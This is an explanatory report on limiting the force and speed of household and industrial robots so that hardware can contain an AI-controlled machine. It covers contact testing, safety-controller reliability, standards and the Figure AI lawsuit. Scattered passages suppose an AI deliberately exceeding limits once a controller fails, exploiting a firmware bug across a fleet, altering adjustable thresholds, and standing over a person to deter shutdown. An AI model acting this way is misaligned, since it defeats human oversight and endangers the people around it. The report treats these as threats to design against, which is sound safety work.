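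Some robots use compressed air or hydraulic fluid instead of motors. Their force is the pressure multiplied by the area of the piston, so a relief valve that opens at a set pressure caps the force. At 2 bar, a piston of 4 square centimetres pushes with 80 newtons. The valve can stick shut or open too slowly to stop a sudden rise in pressure, and it doesn't remove the energy already stored in compressed air. Soft, inflatable robots also store this energy, even though they are gentle to touch. Sabelhaus, Patterson and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Supervisory Control of Soft Robot Actuators*, point out that air-filled actuators can burst and that heat-driven ones can burn skin or start fires.

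A mechanical governor limits speed without electronics. In steam engine governors, spinning weights flew outwards and closed a valve. *人間共存型ロボットのための小型メカニカル安全装置の設計* (Sato, Sato and Kai, 2019) proposes a compact device that is fitted to each driveshaft of a robot and stops the robot if the shaft turns unexpectedly fast. The device contains no motor, controller or battery, so it works even if the robot's computer breaks down.

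A governor of this kind can act only after the shaft is already turning too fast. It also measures only one joint, while the speed of the hand depends on all of them. If the shoulder turns a 0.6-metre arm at 2 radians per second, the hand moves at 1.2 metres per second. If the elbow also turns a 0.3-metre forearm in the same direction at the same rate, the hand reaches 1.8 metres per second, although neither joint is turning faster than 2 radians per second. Designers therefore have to set the threshold for each joint on the assumption that every other joint is at its own limit.

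### Springs, light links and padding

Many designers put a spring between the motor and the link it moves. In a collision the spring gives way first, so for a moment the person feels the link's inertia but not the motor's reflected inertia. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists these series elastic actuators among devices that absorb shocks and restrict excessive forces. The spring softens a sudden blow, but in a long push the motor winds it up until the full torque reaches the person.

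Springs also store energy, which can drive the arm faster than its speed cap. Suppose the 100:1 arm has a spring with a stiffness of 200 newton-metres per radian. The robot hooks its hand under the edge of a table and pulls with its full 100 newton-metres, which twists the spring by half a radian and stores 25 joules. When the hand slips free, that energy alone can throw the 2-kilogram links forward at 5 metres per second, although the gearbox prevents the motor from driving the hand faster than 2.9 metres per second. A mechanical stop can limit the stored energy by limiting how far the spring twists. Morgan and colleagues note that a spring also slows the arm's response and can leave it too floppy to apply force accurately.

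Light links reduce the energy of a blow at any given speed, and they cannot fail suddenly, but their benefit disappears when the robot picks up something heavy. Padding makes the contact less stiff. In the specification's model, the peak force grows with the square root of the stiffness, so padding that cuts the combined stiffness to a quarter halves the force. Padding stops helping once it is fully compressed. A centimetre of foam that pushes back with 280 newtons absorbs at most 2.8 joules, and the 10:1 arm's swing delivers 17 joules. Padding spreads a sustained push over a larger area but does not reduce its force, and it does not cover a tool in the robot's hand.

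### 1X's household robot

NEO, 1X's humanoid for the home, combines several of these measures. Its motors pull on tendons, cords that run to the joints, so the heavy parts can sit away from the fingers. 1X's *NEO's Hands* (2026) gives gear ratios of about 5:1 to 15:1 for the hands, compared with 100:1 or 200:1 in many other robot hands. A person can push a finger back, and the fingers yield when a closing drawer pinches them. A soft plastic lattice covers the body, and 1X encloses the joints so they can't trap a person's skin.

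According to 1X's *A Gearless Future*, the motors in a conventional humanoid with 80:1 gearing can make its foot feel 24 kilograms heavier, compared with 0.5 kilograms in 1X's system. These are the company's own figures, but they are plausible because reducing the gear ratio from 80:1 to about 12:1 with the same rotor would produce the whole difference.

The robot is still strong and fast. 1X's *NEO* states that the robot can surpass human strength, and lists a weight of 66 pounds (30 kilograms), a lifting capacity of 154 pounds (70 kilograms), a running speed of 6.2 metres per second and a hand speed of 8 metres per second. Even if the hand had an effective mass of only 1 kilogram, the specification's formula would allow about 1.8 metres per second for a brief blow to the chest without padding. At its full running speed, the robot would have nearly 580 joules of kinetic energy.

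1X also lists a Head Injury Criterion below 250 but does not give an impact speed with it. The crash tests with industrial robots showed that a score in that range does not rule out broken facial bones or injury to a trapped person.

Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, describes NEO as soft-bodied and slow-moving. If the hardware can move a hand at 8 metres per second, presumably software keeps it slow. NEO's construction makes an accident at a given speed less harmful than it would be with a heavily geared robot, but its published figures do not show a hardware limit on force or speed that would serve for containment.

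### Safety functions in the motor drive

If a robot's mechanics allow dangerous speeds, engineers usually add a circuit that cuts the motor's power. The International Electrotechnical Commission has standardised a set of such safety functions for motor drives, the electronics that feed current to a motor. The standard is IEC 61800-5-2, the functional-safety part of *Adjustable speed electrical power drive systems* (2026).

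The basic function is safe torque off. A brushless motor turns only while transistors in the drive switch its current on and off in the right order, and each transistor needs a small driver circuit to operate. In Texas Instruments' *TIDA-01599*, a reference design for such a drive, two separate channels cut the supply to all six of these driver circuits. Without that supply the transistors cannot switch, so the motor will not produce sustained torque, whatever commands the main computer sends. A small danger remains, because the motor can jerk through part of a turn if two transistors fail at the same moment in a way that lets current through.

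Schneider Electric's *Definitions* explains that safe torque off lets the motor coast to a stop without braking it, and that the function is meant to prevent an unintended start. ABB's *Typical safety functions* adds that a hanging load needs a mechanical brake, for which there is a companion function. A standing humanoid poses a similar problem, since it may fall when it loses power.

Safely limited speed builds on this by monitoring the motor's speed and, above a set value, cutting the torque, either immediately or after braking the motor. Other functions in the same family can restrict torque, acceleration, direction or position, according to Nidec's *Machine safety functions in variable speed drives* (2017). Buyers need to distinguish these from the "safely monitored" versions, which Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2* describes as reporting a breach but not stopping it.

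The safely limited speed function lets the motor exceed the limit briefly. If the 100:1 arm is accelerating with its full 167 newtons and the drive takes 10 milliseconds to react, the hand gains another 0.35 metres per second before the torque stops, so a hand limited to 0.5 metres per second can reach 0.85. The weaker 10:1 arm would gain only 0.08, so a speed monitor is more effective when the force is low. The limit is usually a number in the drive's safety firmware, and attackers have already compromised programmable safety controllers in industry.

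Limits in ordinary control software look similar from the outside. The PR2, a research robot that Willow Garage released in 2010, has limits on force, speed and position for each joint. *Joint Safety Limits Explained* describes how the software enforces them. If a program commands 50 newtons from a joint limited to 30, the software passes on 30. As a joint approaches its speed limit, the software lowers the permitted force, reaching zero at the limit, and it applies a braking force beyond that. Someone who moves the arm by hand towards the end of its range feels a springlike resistance, which the software also creates, according to *Safety system*, a ROS tutorial for the robot.

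These limits protect the robot well against a careless programmer. But they are set in a description file, and they apply only to commands that pass through the checking software.

Real products mix all of these methods. *Fauna Sprout* (2026), by the Fauna Robotics team, describes a humanoid 1.07 metres tall that weighs 22.7 kilograms, with soft panels and modest joint torques. Separate processors run a safety system that keeps working when the main software fails. The robot's small size is a hardware-enforced limit, but the 12-newton limit on its fingertip grip is a software setting.

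### Autopilots that a pilot can overpower

Aviation has long experience with machines that a person must be able to overpower by hand. An aircraft autopilot moves the controls with servos, small motors connected to the same stick or wheel that the pilot holds. The US rule for small aircraft in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) let designers choose between an autopilot that the pilots could disengage quickly and positively and one that a single pilot could overpower well enough to control the aeroplane.

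For aircraft without a quick-disconnect button on the control wheel, older guidance in the FAA's *ACJ 25.1329* (2022) allowed the force needed to overpower the autopilot to briefly reach 50 pounds (220 newtons) to raise or lower the nose, 30 pounds (130 newtons) to roll and 150 pounds (670 newtons) on the rudder pedals. Modern autopilots for light aircraft can require much less force. Robinson Helicopter (2023) states that a pilot can override its autopilot with a few pounds of force on the stick, without switching it off.

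Autopilot makers use different methods to ensure that a pilot can overpower the servo. Garmin's *Flight Control* describes a servo whose motor control limits its speed and torque, and whose slip clutch lets the pilot override it in an emergency. In Trio Avionics' *Pro Pilot User Manual*, a nut on the servo's output shaft sets the force at which the clutch slips, so someone has to turn the nut with a spanner to raise the limit. Dynon Avionics (2014) leaves out the clutch, which it considers prone to failure, and uses servos that a pilot can overpower directly. The pilot can also cut power to the servos with a switch or circuit breaker.

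These limits need maintenance. CASA's *Automatic Pilot Servos, Servo-Disconnects and Overpower Forces* (2011), a bulletin from Australia's aviation regulator, warns that servos sometimes deteriorate until their safety mechanisms no longer work, often for lack of lubrication. Servos that look alike may also have very different overpower forces, so a mechanic can remove the limit by fitting the wrong part. The bulletin repeats advice first issued in 1972 that the regulator still considered valid.

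Overpowering the autopilot at the stick may not be enough either. Many autopilots also control the trim, a separate adjustment that relieves steady loads on the controls. Flying's *Autopilot Trim* warns that when a pilot fights an engaged autopilot, the trim can run in the opposite direction. The aeroplane then gets steadily harder to hold, even though the servo is as weak as its designers intended. A household robot could have a similar problem if its arms were weak but its legs or body weight could still pin someone.

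The autopilot shows that a machine can do valuable work while remaining weaker than the person beside it. But this safeguard depends on a trained adult at the controls who notices when something is wrong. An autopilot with a few pounds of force can still fly an aeroplane into a hillside if nobody pushes back, and a toddler or a sleeping person at home cannot be expected to push back against a robot.

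## How are a robot's force and speed limits tested?

In a contact test, the robot hits or squeezes an instrument that gives way like part of a human body, and the tester compares the reading with the pain limits in ISO/TS 15066. ISO/PAS 5672, published in 2023, specifies the standard method. Fraunhofer IFF's *New ISO Standard for Testing the Forces of Cobot Collisions* describes how the institute developed it with international partners. The institute also took part in COVR, a European research project whose published protocols explain such tests in detail.

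### A contact test step by step

COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object* (2021) describes an instrument that measures the force and pressure of a collision. A plate sits on a spring, which pushes against a load cell, a sensor that turns force into an electrical signal. Padding on the plate imitates soft tissue, and a thin film on top records the highest pressure at each point. The tester uses a spring of 150 newtons per millimetre and a hard pad 7 millimetres thick to represent a forehead, or a spring of 10 newtons per millimetre and a soft pad 21 millimetres thick to represent a belly. The frame behind the instrument must be at least 20 times as stiff as the stiffest spring, because a frame that bends would soften the impact.

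The test then goes as follows:

1. From a risk assessment, the tester lists each way the robot might hit someone, with the body part, tool, load, posture and speed.
2. The tester installs the robot's final program, lets the robot warm up for an hour and switches off any protective function that lacks a safety rating.
3. The tester places the instrument at the point of contact, square to the robot's path, and backs the robot up far enough to reach its programmed speed.
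4. The robot hits the instrument while the load cell takes at least 1,000 readings a second.
5. The tester repeats the blow twice and compares the highest force and pressure of the three runs with the limits.

COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object* (2021) covers trapping. For each run, the tester finds the maximum force in the first half-second and the maximum force after that, and compares them with the limits for brief and sustained contact, respectively. If the robot fails, the usual remedy is to slow it down in its program and test again.

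A blow to a body part that can move away needs a correction, because the instrument is fixed to a frame and cannot recoil. The tester multiplies the reading by

R = √(m_person / (m_person + m_robot))

This follows from the collision formula in ISO/TS 15066, in which force grows with the square root of the reduced mass. The tester can estimate the robot's effective mass from the reading itself:

m_robot = (2/π) × F × T / v

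Here F is the peak force, T is the time the force takes to reach its peak and v is the robot's speed before contact. At the peak, the spring has just stopped the robot, so the force has cancelled all of its momentum. The factor 2/π appears because the force rises roughly like the first quarter of a sine wave, whose average height is 2/π of its peak.

In COVR's worked example, a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second produces a peak force of 330 newtons after 0.24 seconds. These figures give the robot an effective mass of 101 kilograms. COVR uses 50 kilograms for a person's arm, so the correction factor R is 0.58 and the corrected force is 191 newtons. The robot passes because the limit for a brief blow to the forearm is 320 newtons. If a table trapped the arm, the full 330 newtons would count and the robot would fail.

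The correction also depends on the body mass the tester assumes. COVR uses 5 kilograms for a hand, whereas ISO/TS 15066 uses 0.6 kilograms. For a 15-kilogram robot, COVR's value gives a corrected force about 2.5 times as high, which makes it much more cautious. ISO/PAS 5672 also allows testers to use an instrument with a movable measuring unit instead of a fixed instrument and the correction.

### How much a reading can vary

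DGUV found that instruments from different makers typically differ by 5 to 10 percent in the peak force they show for the same load. The position of the instrument and the timing of the robot's stop can affect the reading far more. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports trapping forces of 98 ± 44 newtons, against a limit of 140. The paper calls this safe because the average is below the limit. But if the 44 is a standard deviation and the readings follow a bell curve, about one in six would exceed 140 newtons. Such a robot would fail about four in ten tests under COVR's rule, which counts the highest of three readings. The paper recommends more precise measurements before real use.

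The force of an impact also depends on the robot arm's position. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) mapped this relationship using 98 measurements on each of two arms, all imitating a blow to the back of the hand. The team discarded readings above 500 newtons, the most its instrument could measure reliably, so the map leaves out the hardest blows.

Even if testers measure the force perfectly, they can disagree about which limit applies. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper named after the specification, points out that the specification defines sustained contact in two ways. One definition covers any contact with a body part that cannot move away, while the other also requires the contact to last. If a robot pins a hand and lets go within half a second, the limit could therefore be 140 or 280 newtons.

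### Reliability ratings for safety controllers

A contact test shows that a limit held on the day of the test. If the limit depends on a safety controller, that controller may fail later, so engineers also estimate how often it will. The standard ISO 13849-1 defines five performance levels, from a to e, by the average rate of dangerous failures. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the safety function unable to do its job. The last column applies these rates to a million robots that run all day, every day.

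| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, for one robot | Dangerous failures per year, for a million robots |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 88,000 to 876,000 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 26,000 to 88,000 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 8,800 to 26,000 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 880 to 8,800 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 88 to 880 |

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required performance level d by default. At 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the boundary between levels d and e, a robot running continuously would average one dangerous failure in about 1,100 years, and a fleet of a million would average one every ten hours. If each robot ran for only four hours a day, the fleet would still have about 150 a year. These figures are for one safety function, and the failure rates add up if a robot relies on several.

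Most of these failures would injure nobody. An injury requires the robot to exceed the limit near a person after the controller fails and before anyone notices the fault. This rarely happens with an ordinary machine, but an AI that kept trying to exceed the limit would succeed as soon as the controller failed.

Engineers calculate a controller's rate of dangerous failures from the expected life of its components, the number of independent channels and the share of faults that self-tests detect. They also allow for events that could disable both channels at once, such as a power surge. Measuring the rate directly is rarely practical because it is so low. To show with 95 percent confidence that a controller has fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, a maker would have to run about 3,400 of them for a year without a dangerous failure.

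The failure rate covers random faults, such as a worn relay. Design errors have no comparable rate, because every unit has the same error from the start, as with the Therac-25's counter. ISO 13849-1 addresses design errors with rules for specifying, reviewing and testing the design, including its software.

A performance level does not measure resistance to an intelligent adversary. Suppose a controller has a bug that only one odd sequence of commands can trigger. Random use might produce that sequence once in a billion hours, but an AI that found it could repeat it at will on every robot with the same firmware. Security engineers have separate standards for deliberate attacks, but robot researchers have studied cybersecurity less than physical safety. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety.

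### Why a general-purpose robot is harder to test

A factory arm that moves the same part along the same path all day has only a few likely points of contact. COVR still requires a separate test for every applicable combination of tool, load, posture, speed and body part, although testers may concentrate on the most dangerous and most likely cases. A household robot with 5 places on its body that might hit someone, 10 common tools, 20 postures and 12 body regions would need 12,000 tests, or 36,000 impacts if each test is done three times. A robot controlled by a learned model also has no fixed path that testers can use to choose the postures.

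Zanella and colleagues note that each new object in the robot's hand can change the test result, because a narrow object lowers the safe force. For example, the pressure limit for a brief blow to the forearm is 360 newtons per square centimetre, so a rod with a blunt end of 0.1 square centimetres may push with only 36 newtons, about a ninth of the 320 newtons allowed for a broad surface.

Changing a robot's software can invalidate its test results, because safety settings are often part of the program. COVR's protocols therefore require a new validation after any modification and recommend locking the controller. A household robot whose maker improves its model every month would need retesting after each update.

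A hardware-enforced limit would remove much of this work. Under COVR, a robot with no safety function to limit its impact must already be tested at its maximum speed, even if its task never requires that speed. For containment, the same rule should apply to any robot whose limits the AI might change. Engineers would run the motors at the highest current and voltage the hardware allows, in the worst posture and with the heaviest load. If the robot passed, a software update could not invalidate the result, although a new tool or a worn clutch still could.

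Testers measure only the contacts listed in the risk assessment, which limits what these tests can show. COVR advises that malicious mischief and vandalism are typically not foreseeable misuse, so the list would probably not include a robot deliberately pinning someone. ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023) also leaves out friction, shearing and falls, and gives no method for identifying contact hazards. It covers only professional use, though testers may apply its methods to consumer robots where appropriate.

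Koetsier (2026) argues in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that polished public demonstrations do not show how a robot handles the rare, messy situations that determine whether it is safe. The article relies on Erikk Cass of iMerit, who wants makers to show that their robots keep learning from failures. iMerit sells data services to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in this view. A robot that kept learning would also need to be retested continually.

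### Standards and law in late 2026

No published ISO standard yet deals specifically with the safety of walking humanoids. The table shows the main documents.

| Standard | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | Industrial robots and their applications | Published in 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must actively balance | Committee draft |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots for personal and commercial use | Final draft, to replace the 2014 edition |
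| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to service and industrial robots | Working draft |

ISO is developing ISO 25785-1 because the industrial standards do not address machines that may fall over when they lose power. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft open for consultation. It will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it will not cover robots in homes. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* gives a three-year timeline from July 2025, which suggests publication around mid-2028. Novanta supplies robot parts and takes part in the standard's working group.

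ISO 13482 covers household robots. Its revised edition has been registered for formal approval since July 2025. It was still unpublished in September 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), which summarises a guide for industrial buyers. China's government has drafted a plan to write at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, covering subjects such as testing and safety governance (People's Daily Online, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026).

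The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will apply from 20 January 2027, before these standards are ready. Manufacturers usually show that they comply with such a law by following a European standard written for it. Without one, a maker of walking humanoids will have to rely more on its own risk assessment to show compliance.

Several of the regulation's requirements apply to force and speed limits. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical hardware and software against accidental or deliberate corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of interventions in that software. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard. This last requirement goes further than a performance level, but it may not cover the robot's own AI, which is not obviously a third party.

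The regulation also bars machines with "self-evolving behaviour" from acting beyond their defined task and movement space. A manufacturer that uses self-evolving machine learning for a safety function must have an independent body assess it. Anyone who later changes a machine, physically or digitally, may take on the manufacturer's duties if the change calls for new protective measures because it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. These rules favour a small, fixed safety controller that the learned model cannot alter, though they do not require one.

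### The Figure AI lawsuit

Manufacturers do not have to publish the results of their impact tests. A dispute at Figure AI, an American maker of humanoid robots, concerns such results. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns. He also alleges that it had dismissed several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly.

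In a complaint quoted in Ngo's *Engineer says he was fired* (2025), Gruendel says he warned executives that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull". The complaint alleges that, during testing, the company's Figure 02 robot produced more than enough force to do so, according to Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*. Newsio's *figure ai sued by whistleblower* (2025) names the executives as Brett Adcock, the chief executive, and Kyle Edelberg, the chief engineer.

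KMJournal reports that a Figure spokesperson told CNBC the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his claims were false. Gruendel is seeking damages and a jury trial. These reports date from soon after he filed the suit and describe no court finding on the test results, so the results are still only an allegation.

The claim is physically plausible, since the German crash tests suggest that a hard blow from a heavy robot can fracture a forehead at speeds much above 2 metres per second. But those tests do not show that Figure's robot produced such a blow. To check, an outsider would need to know the robot's speed and posture, how stiff the instrument was and whether it could recoil. It would also matter whether the robot could reach that speed in normal use, or only after someone had switched off a software limit.

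## What do force and speed limits cost in useful work?

A robot too weak to hurt anyone can fold laundry but not lift a person out of bed. The useful work lost to a force limit is fairly easy to estimate, because holding up an object takes a force equal to its weight, about 10 newtons per kilogram.

### Which jobs fit under the limits

The table compares typical jobs with two of the sustained-force limits in ISO/TS 15066, which are 65 newtons for the face and 140 newtons for the chest or hand. If the robot can reach someone's face, a fixed hardware limit has to keep its force to 65 newtons or less.

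| Job | Force needed (N) | Within 65 N? | Within 140 N? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a damp 1-kilogram towel | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Opening a light interior door | 22 | Yes | Yes |
| Carrying an 8-kilogram bag of shopping | 78 | No | Yes |
| Starting to open a heavy fire door | up to 133 | No | Barely |
| Moving a 20-kilogram box in a factory | 196 | No | No |
| Lifting a 75-kilogram person from bed | 736 | No | No |

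The door figures are the maximum forces that common US accessibility and fire rules allow, and the other loads are examples. A robot can carry the shopping in two trips, but it has to lift a person in one go.

The motor also has to hold up the arm. Suppose the arm's weight amounts to 20 newtons at the hand. When the arm lifts, the motor works against this weight, but when the arm pushes down, the weight adds to the push. To keep the downward push within 65 newtons, the motor may supply only 45 newtons. That leaves 25 newtons for lifting a load, or about 2.5 kilograms. If a spring or counterweight balances the arm, the load can rise to 6.6 kilograms without raising the maximum downward push.

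The force a robot needs also depends on how it holds an object. To carry an 8-kilogram box between two flat palms with a friction coefficient of 0.4, each hand has to press inwards with 98 newtons, which is more than the box weighs. A robot that slides a tray under the box doesn't have to squeeze it.

A speed limit makes jobs slower but rarely impossible. If folding a shirt takes 8 metres of hand movement, a robot limited to 0.10 metres per second takes 80 seconds per shirt and 40 minutes for a load of 30. That delay hardly matters if everyone is asleep or out of the house, but the robot would be far too slow for an assembly line.

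### The fixed limits of 2006

ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2006), since withdrawn, was an early attempt at a universal limit. It allowed a robot to work beside people if the robot stayed within any one of three limits: a speed of 0.25 metres per second, a power of 80 watts or a force of 150 newtons.

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, by Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, called these requirements "quite restrictive, too undifferentiated" because the same numbers applied to every robot and every part of the body. Their lightweight arm had struck a crash-test dummy at up to eight times the speed limit, with very low injury scores.

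The rule was also too loose, because a robot had to meet only one condition. A robot that could push with thousands of newtons met the speed condition if it moved slowly, although it could still crush someone against a wall. A robot limited to 150 newtons met the force condition even with a knife in its gripper. Haddadin and colleagues cite measurements in which a knife penetrated bare skin at an average of about 77 newtons.

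The 2011 edition replaced the fixed values with risk assessment. The designer of each application lists the ways it could hurt someone, judges how likely and how severe each injury would be, and sets limits accordingly. DGUV had drawn up recommendations to help companies do this, and its limits for parts of the body were later included in ISO/TS 15066. In the 2025 edition, the risk assessment also determines how reliable safety controllers must be, according to KAN's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*. IBF Solutions reports that this edition became a harmonised standard under the EU's Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026, which makes it easier for manufacturers to show they comply with the law.

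Complaints continued after the change. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of German companies that install robots. Three-quarters of the respondents said safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve, and they named ISO/TS 15066 most often. Of the problems they reported, 44 percent concerned the risk assessment, which they found slow and subjective.

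Risk assessment works best when the designer knows what the robot will do. Nobody can list everything a general-purpose AI might do with an arm, so for containment a fixed limit is easier to defend than a risk assessment. The limit would have to cap force and speed together, both below the 2006 values, which are too high for contact with a face.

### How much output a slower robot loses

Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, measured the loss with a KUKA LBR iiwa, an arm designed to work near people. The arm repeated a simple pick-and-place task 20 times, which took 154 seconds with nobody in the way and a top speed of 1 metre per second. The team then limited it to 0.42 metres per second, a little below the speed that the specification's formula allows for a blow to the chest. The same work took 256 seconds, so the arm's rate of output fell by 40 percent. Even the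 lower speed was acceptable only if something else protected the person's head.

The slower run would have taken even longer, 367 seconds, if the arm had been moving at top speed throughout. Presumably it spent much of each cycle starting, stopping and doing other things that the limit hardly affected. If these took a fixed 80 seconds, a limit of 0.10 metres per second would stretch the task to about 820 seconds, more than five times its original length. This is a rough extrapolation from two measurements.

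Zanella and colleagues calculated a speed limit of 0.10 metres per second for a Franka arm that might trap someone's head. If the arm had information showing which part of the body it might hit and that the person was free to recoil, the average limit rose to 1.5 metres per second for the chest and 2.2 for the hands. An arm without this information is limited to about 5 or 6 percent of those speeds. These are calculated limits rather than measured output, but they give a fair idea of what is lost with a hardware cap, which applies equally to a hand and a face.

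Software can recover some of the loss. In *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, a real arm moving at 0.6 metres per second finished its task 45 percent faster with a collision threshold that adapted to the situation than with a fixed one. It also stopped about half as often. For containment, though, an adjustable threshold is a weakness if the AI can change it.

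### Moving fast until someone comes near

The main alternative to limiting force is speed and separation monitoring, which lets the robot move dangerously fast while nobody is near. Sensors detect anyone approaching, and the robot must slow down or stop before they can touch it. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes the usual industrial version, a light curtain around the workspace that stops the robot when someone crosses it.

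How far away a robot must begin stopping depends on the person's movement as well as its own. Svarny and colleagues assumed that the person walks at 1.6 metres per second and that the arm takes 0.1 seconds to react, then 0.43 seconds to stop. In those 0.53 seconds the person covers 0.85 metres. The arm travels 0.1 metres before it reacts and about 0.22 metres while braking, so it has to begin stopping when the person is 1.17 metres away.

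The team tested several versions while an operator periodically reached in to replace an object:

| How the arm responded | Time for the task (s) | Extra time compared with full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed, no operator | 154 | None |
| Always slow, no operator | 256 | 66% |
| Stopped when the operator came near its base | 267 | 73% |
| Slowed, then stopped, by distance from its base | 254 | 65% |
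| Stopped when the operator came near its moving parts | 257 | 67% |
| Slowed, then stopped, by distance from its moving parts | 231 | 50% |
| Slowed near the body, stopped only near the head | 228 | 48% |

Stopping the arm every time someone approached was no faster than moving it slowly all the time. Combining the two methods worked best, with the arm slowing to a speed at which contact would be tolerable and stopping only when it had to. The test used one arm doing a mock task, and stopping would compare better if people came near the arm less often.

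*Combining Speed and Separation Monitoring with Power and Force Limiting*, by Lucci, Lacevic and colleagues, shows that which method lets a robot move faster depends on how close people are. Under separation monitoring, the permitted speed is the distance to the person divided by the robot's stopping time. An arm that needs half a second to stop may move at 2 metres per second when the person is a metre away, but at only 0.2 when they are 10 centimetres away. In the paper's example of a 14-kilogram arm, force limiting allows the higher speed at distances below about 13 centimetres. Force limiting therefore suits a robot that works beside someone all day, while separation monitoring suits one that people approach only occasionally.

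Productivity gains in real factories may be modest. Bajrami and colleagues recorded where operators stood over several shifts in two working robot cells. In one, they used the record to reduce the safety distance from 1.74 to 1.44 metres. Productivity across the two cells rose an average of 9 percent. They also cite a 61 percent cut in task time from a system that continually adjusts its safety zones, but that result assumed idealised sensing. A smaller zone is not always better because, although people trigger fewer stops, the robot may have to move more slowly to stop in the shorter distance.

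All of these gains weaken condition 2, because the motors can deliver a dangerous blow and only sensors and code prevent it. Svarny and colleagues used an ordinary depth camera and a neural network that finds parts of the body, neither of which had a safety rating. The camera could also misjudge the position of someone partly hidden.

A factory can do better by connecting a certified laser scanner to a safety controller that the AI cannot alter. In Bajrami and colleagues' cells, a laser scanner stopped the robot, and the camera only helped engineers choose the zone. The size of the zone is still a setting, however. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 requires such settings to be protected against unauthorised change.

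Separation is much harder in a home. Svarny and colleagues' simplest version, which measured distance from the arm's base, had to stop for anyone within about 2 metres, and many kitchens are barely wider than that. Friedrich (2026) points out in *AI can’t outrun a humanoid’s hardware* that a humanoid helping in the home cannot depend on staying apart from people. It may have to hand someone a cup or steady them as they stand up.

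### Why a walking robot is harder to limit

A walking robot stands on one leg during each step, so each leg must be able to push against the floor with at least the robot's full weight, and it could push a person just as hard. For a 60-kilogram robot, that force is about 590 newtons, nine times the limit for sustained force on a person's face.

The legs also have to move fast. With the centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, a small lean grows almost threefold every 0.3 seconds unless the robot corrects it. After a shove, the robot may need to put a foot down 40 centimetres away within 0.4 seconds, which requires an average foot speed of 1 metre per second. A speed limit low enough to make the feet harmless would therefore make falls more likely.

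Cutting the power would make such a robot collapse. The energy available in the fall is its mass times gravity times the height of its centre of mass:

60 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.9 m ≈ 530 joules

The limits that Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi list allow a brief blow to the chest to put only about 1.6 joules into the flesh. The robot's fall releases more than 300 times as much energy. Someone underneath would not absorb all of it, but even a tenth could be dangerous. If the robot toppled like a rigid pole 1.8 metres tall, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second.

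Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, written by the technology chief of the safety company FORT Robotics, warns that a robot's fall after an emergency stop may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. It calls for robots to slow down, reroute or pause before resorting to an emergency stop. This is sensible for ordinary accidents, but it relies more on software for safety. An AI that wanted to avoid being switched off could also stand over someone to deter people from cutting its power.

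Synapticon's *Humanoid Robot Safety* describes a system meant to make falls gentler, called Safe Guided Falling, which the company built for a humanoid manufacturer. When a fall is unavoidable, the motor drives resist the movement of the joints instead of letting them go limp. A separate safety controller manages up to 30 joints and calculates the robot's position and the safety zones around it. Synapticon sells the controller and gives no test results.

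If the robot folds at the knees and hips until its centre of mass is 0.4 metres high, the joints can absorb about 295 of the 530 joules. The robot still releases the other 235 if it then tips over. Folding this way requires working drives, sensors and calculations. A simpler backup would be a relay that short-circuits the motor windings when the power fails. This makes the motors resist turning, which could slow the joints without power or software, but it could not steer the robot away from a child.

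A designer can avoid much of the problem by making the robot smaller or giving it wheels. Fauna's 22.7-kilogram Sprout would release roughly 120 joules in a fall, assuming its centre of mass is halfway up its body. A robot with a wide wheeled base and its batteries at the bottom can stay upright without power, but it cannot climb stairs, and its arms still need brakes or counterweights.

### Can a harmless humanoid be useful?

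Some developers think force limits rule out too much of the work people want robots to do. *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019), by Veo Robotics, calls force-limited robots "too weak and slow for most durable goods manufacturing". Veo had a commercial interest because it was promoting separation monitoring, but the force needed to lift a 20-kilogram box supports its point.

The same objection applies to a generalist robot. Sinha and colleagues describe one that might fold laundry, prepare meals, repair a car or care for a sick relative. Loosening a wheel nut or lifting a patient takes enough force to injure someone, so a robot that can do all the physical work of a strong adult can also hurt people as a strong adult can.

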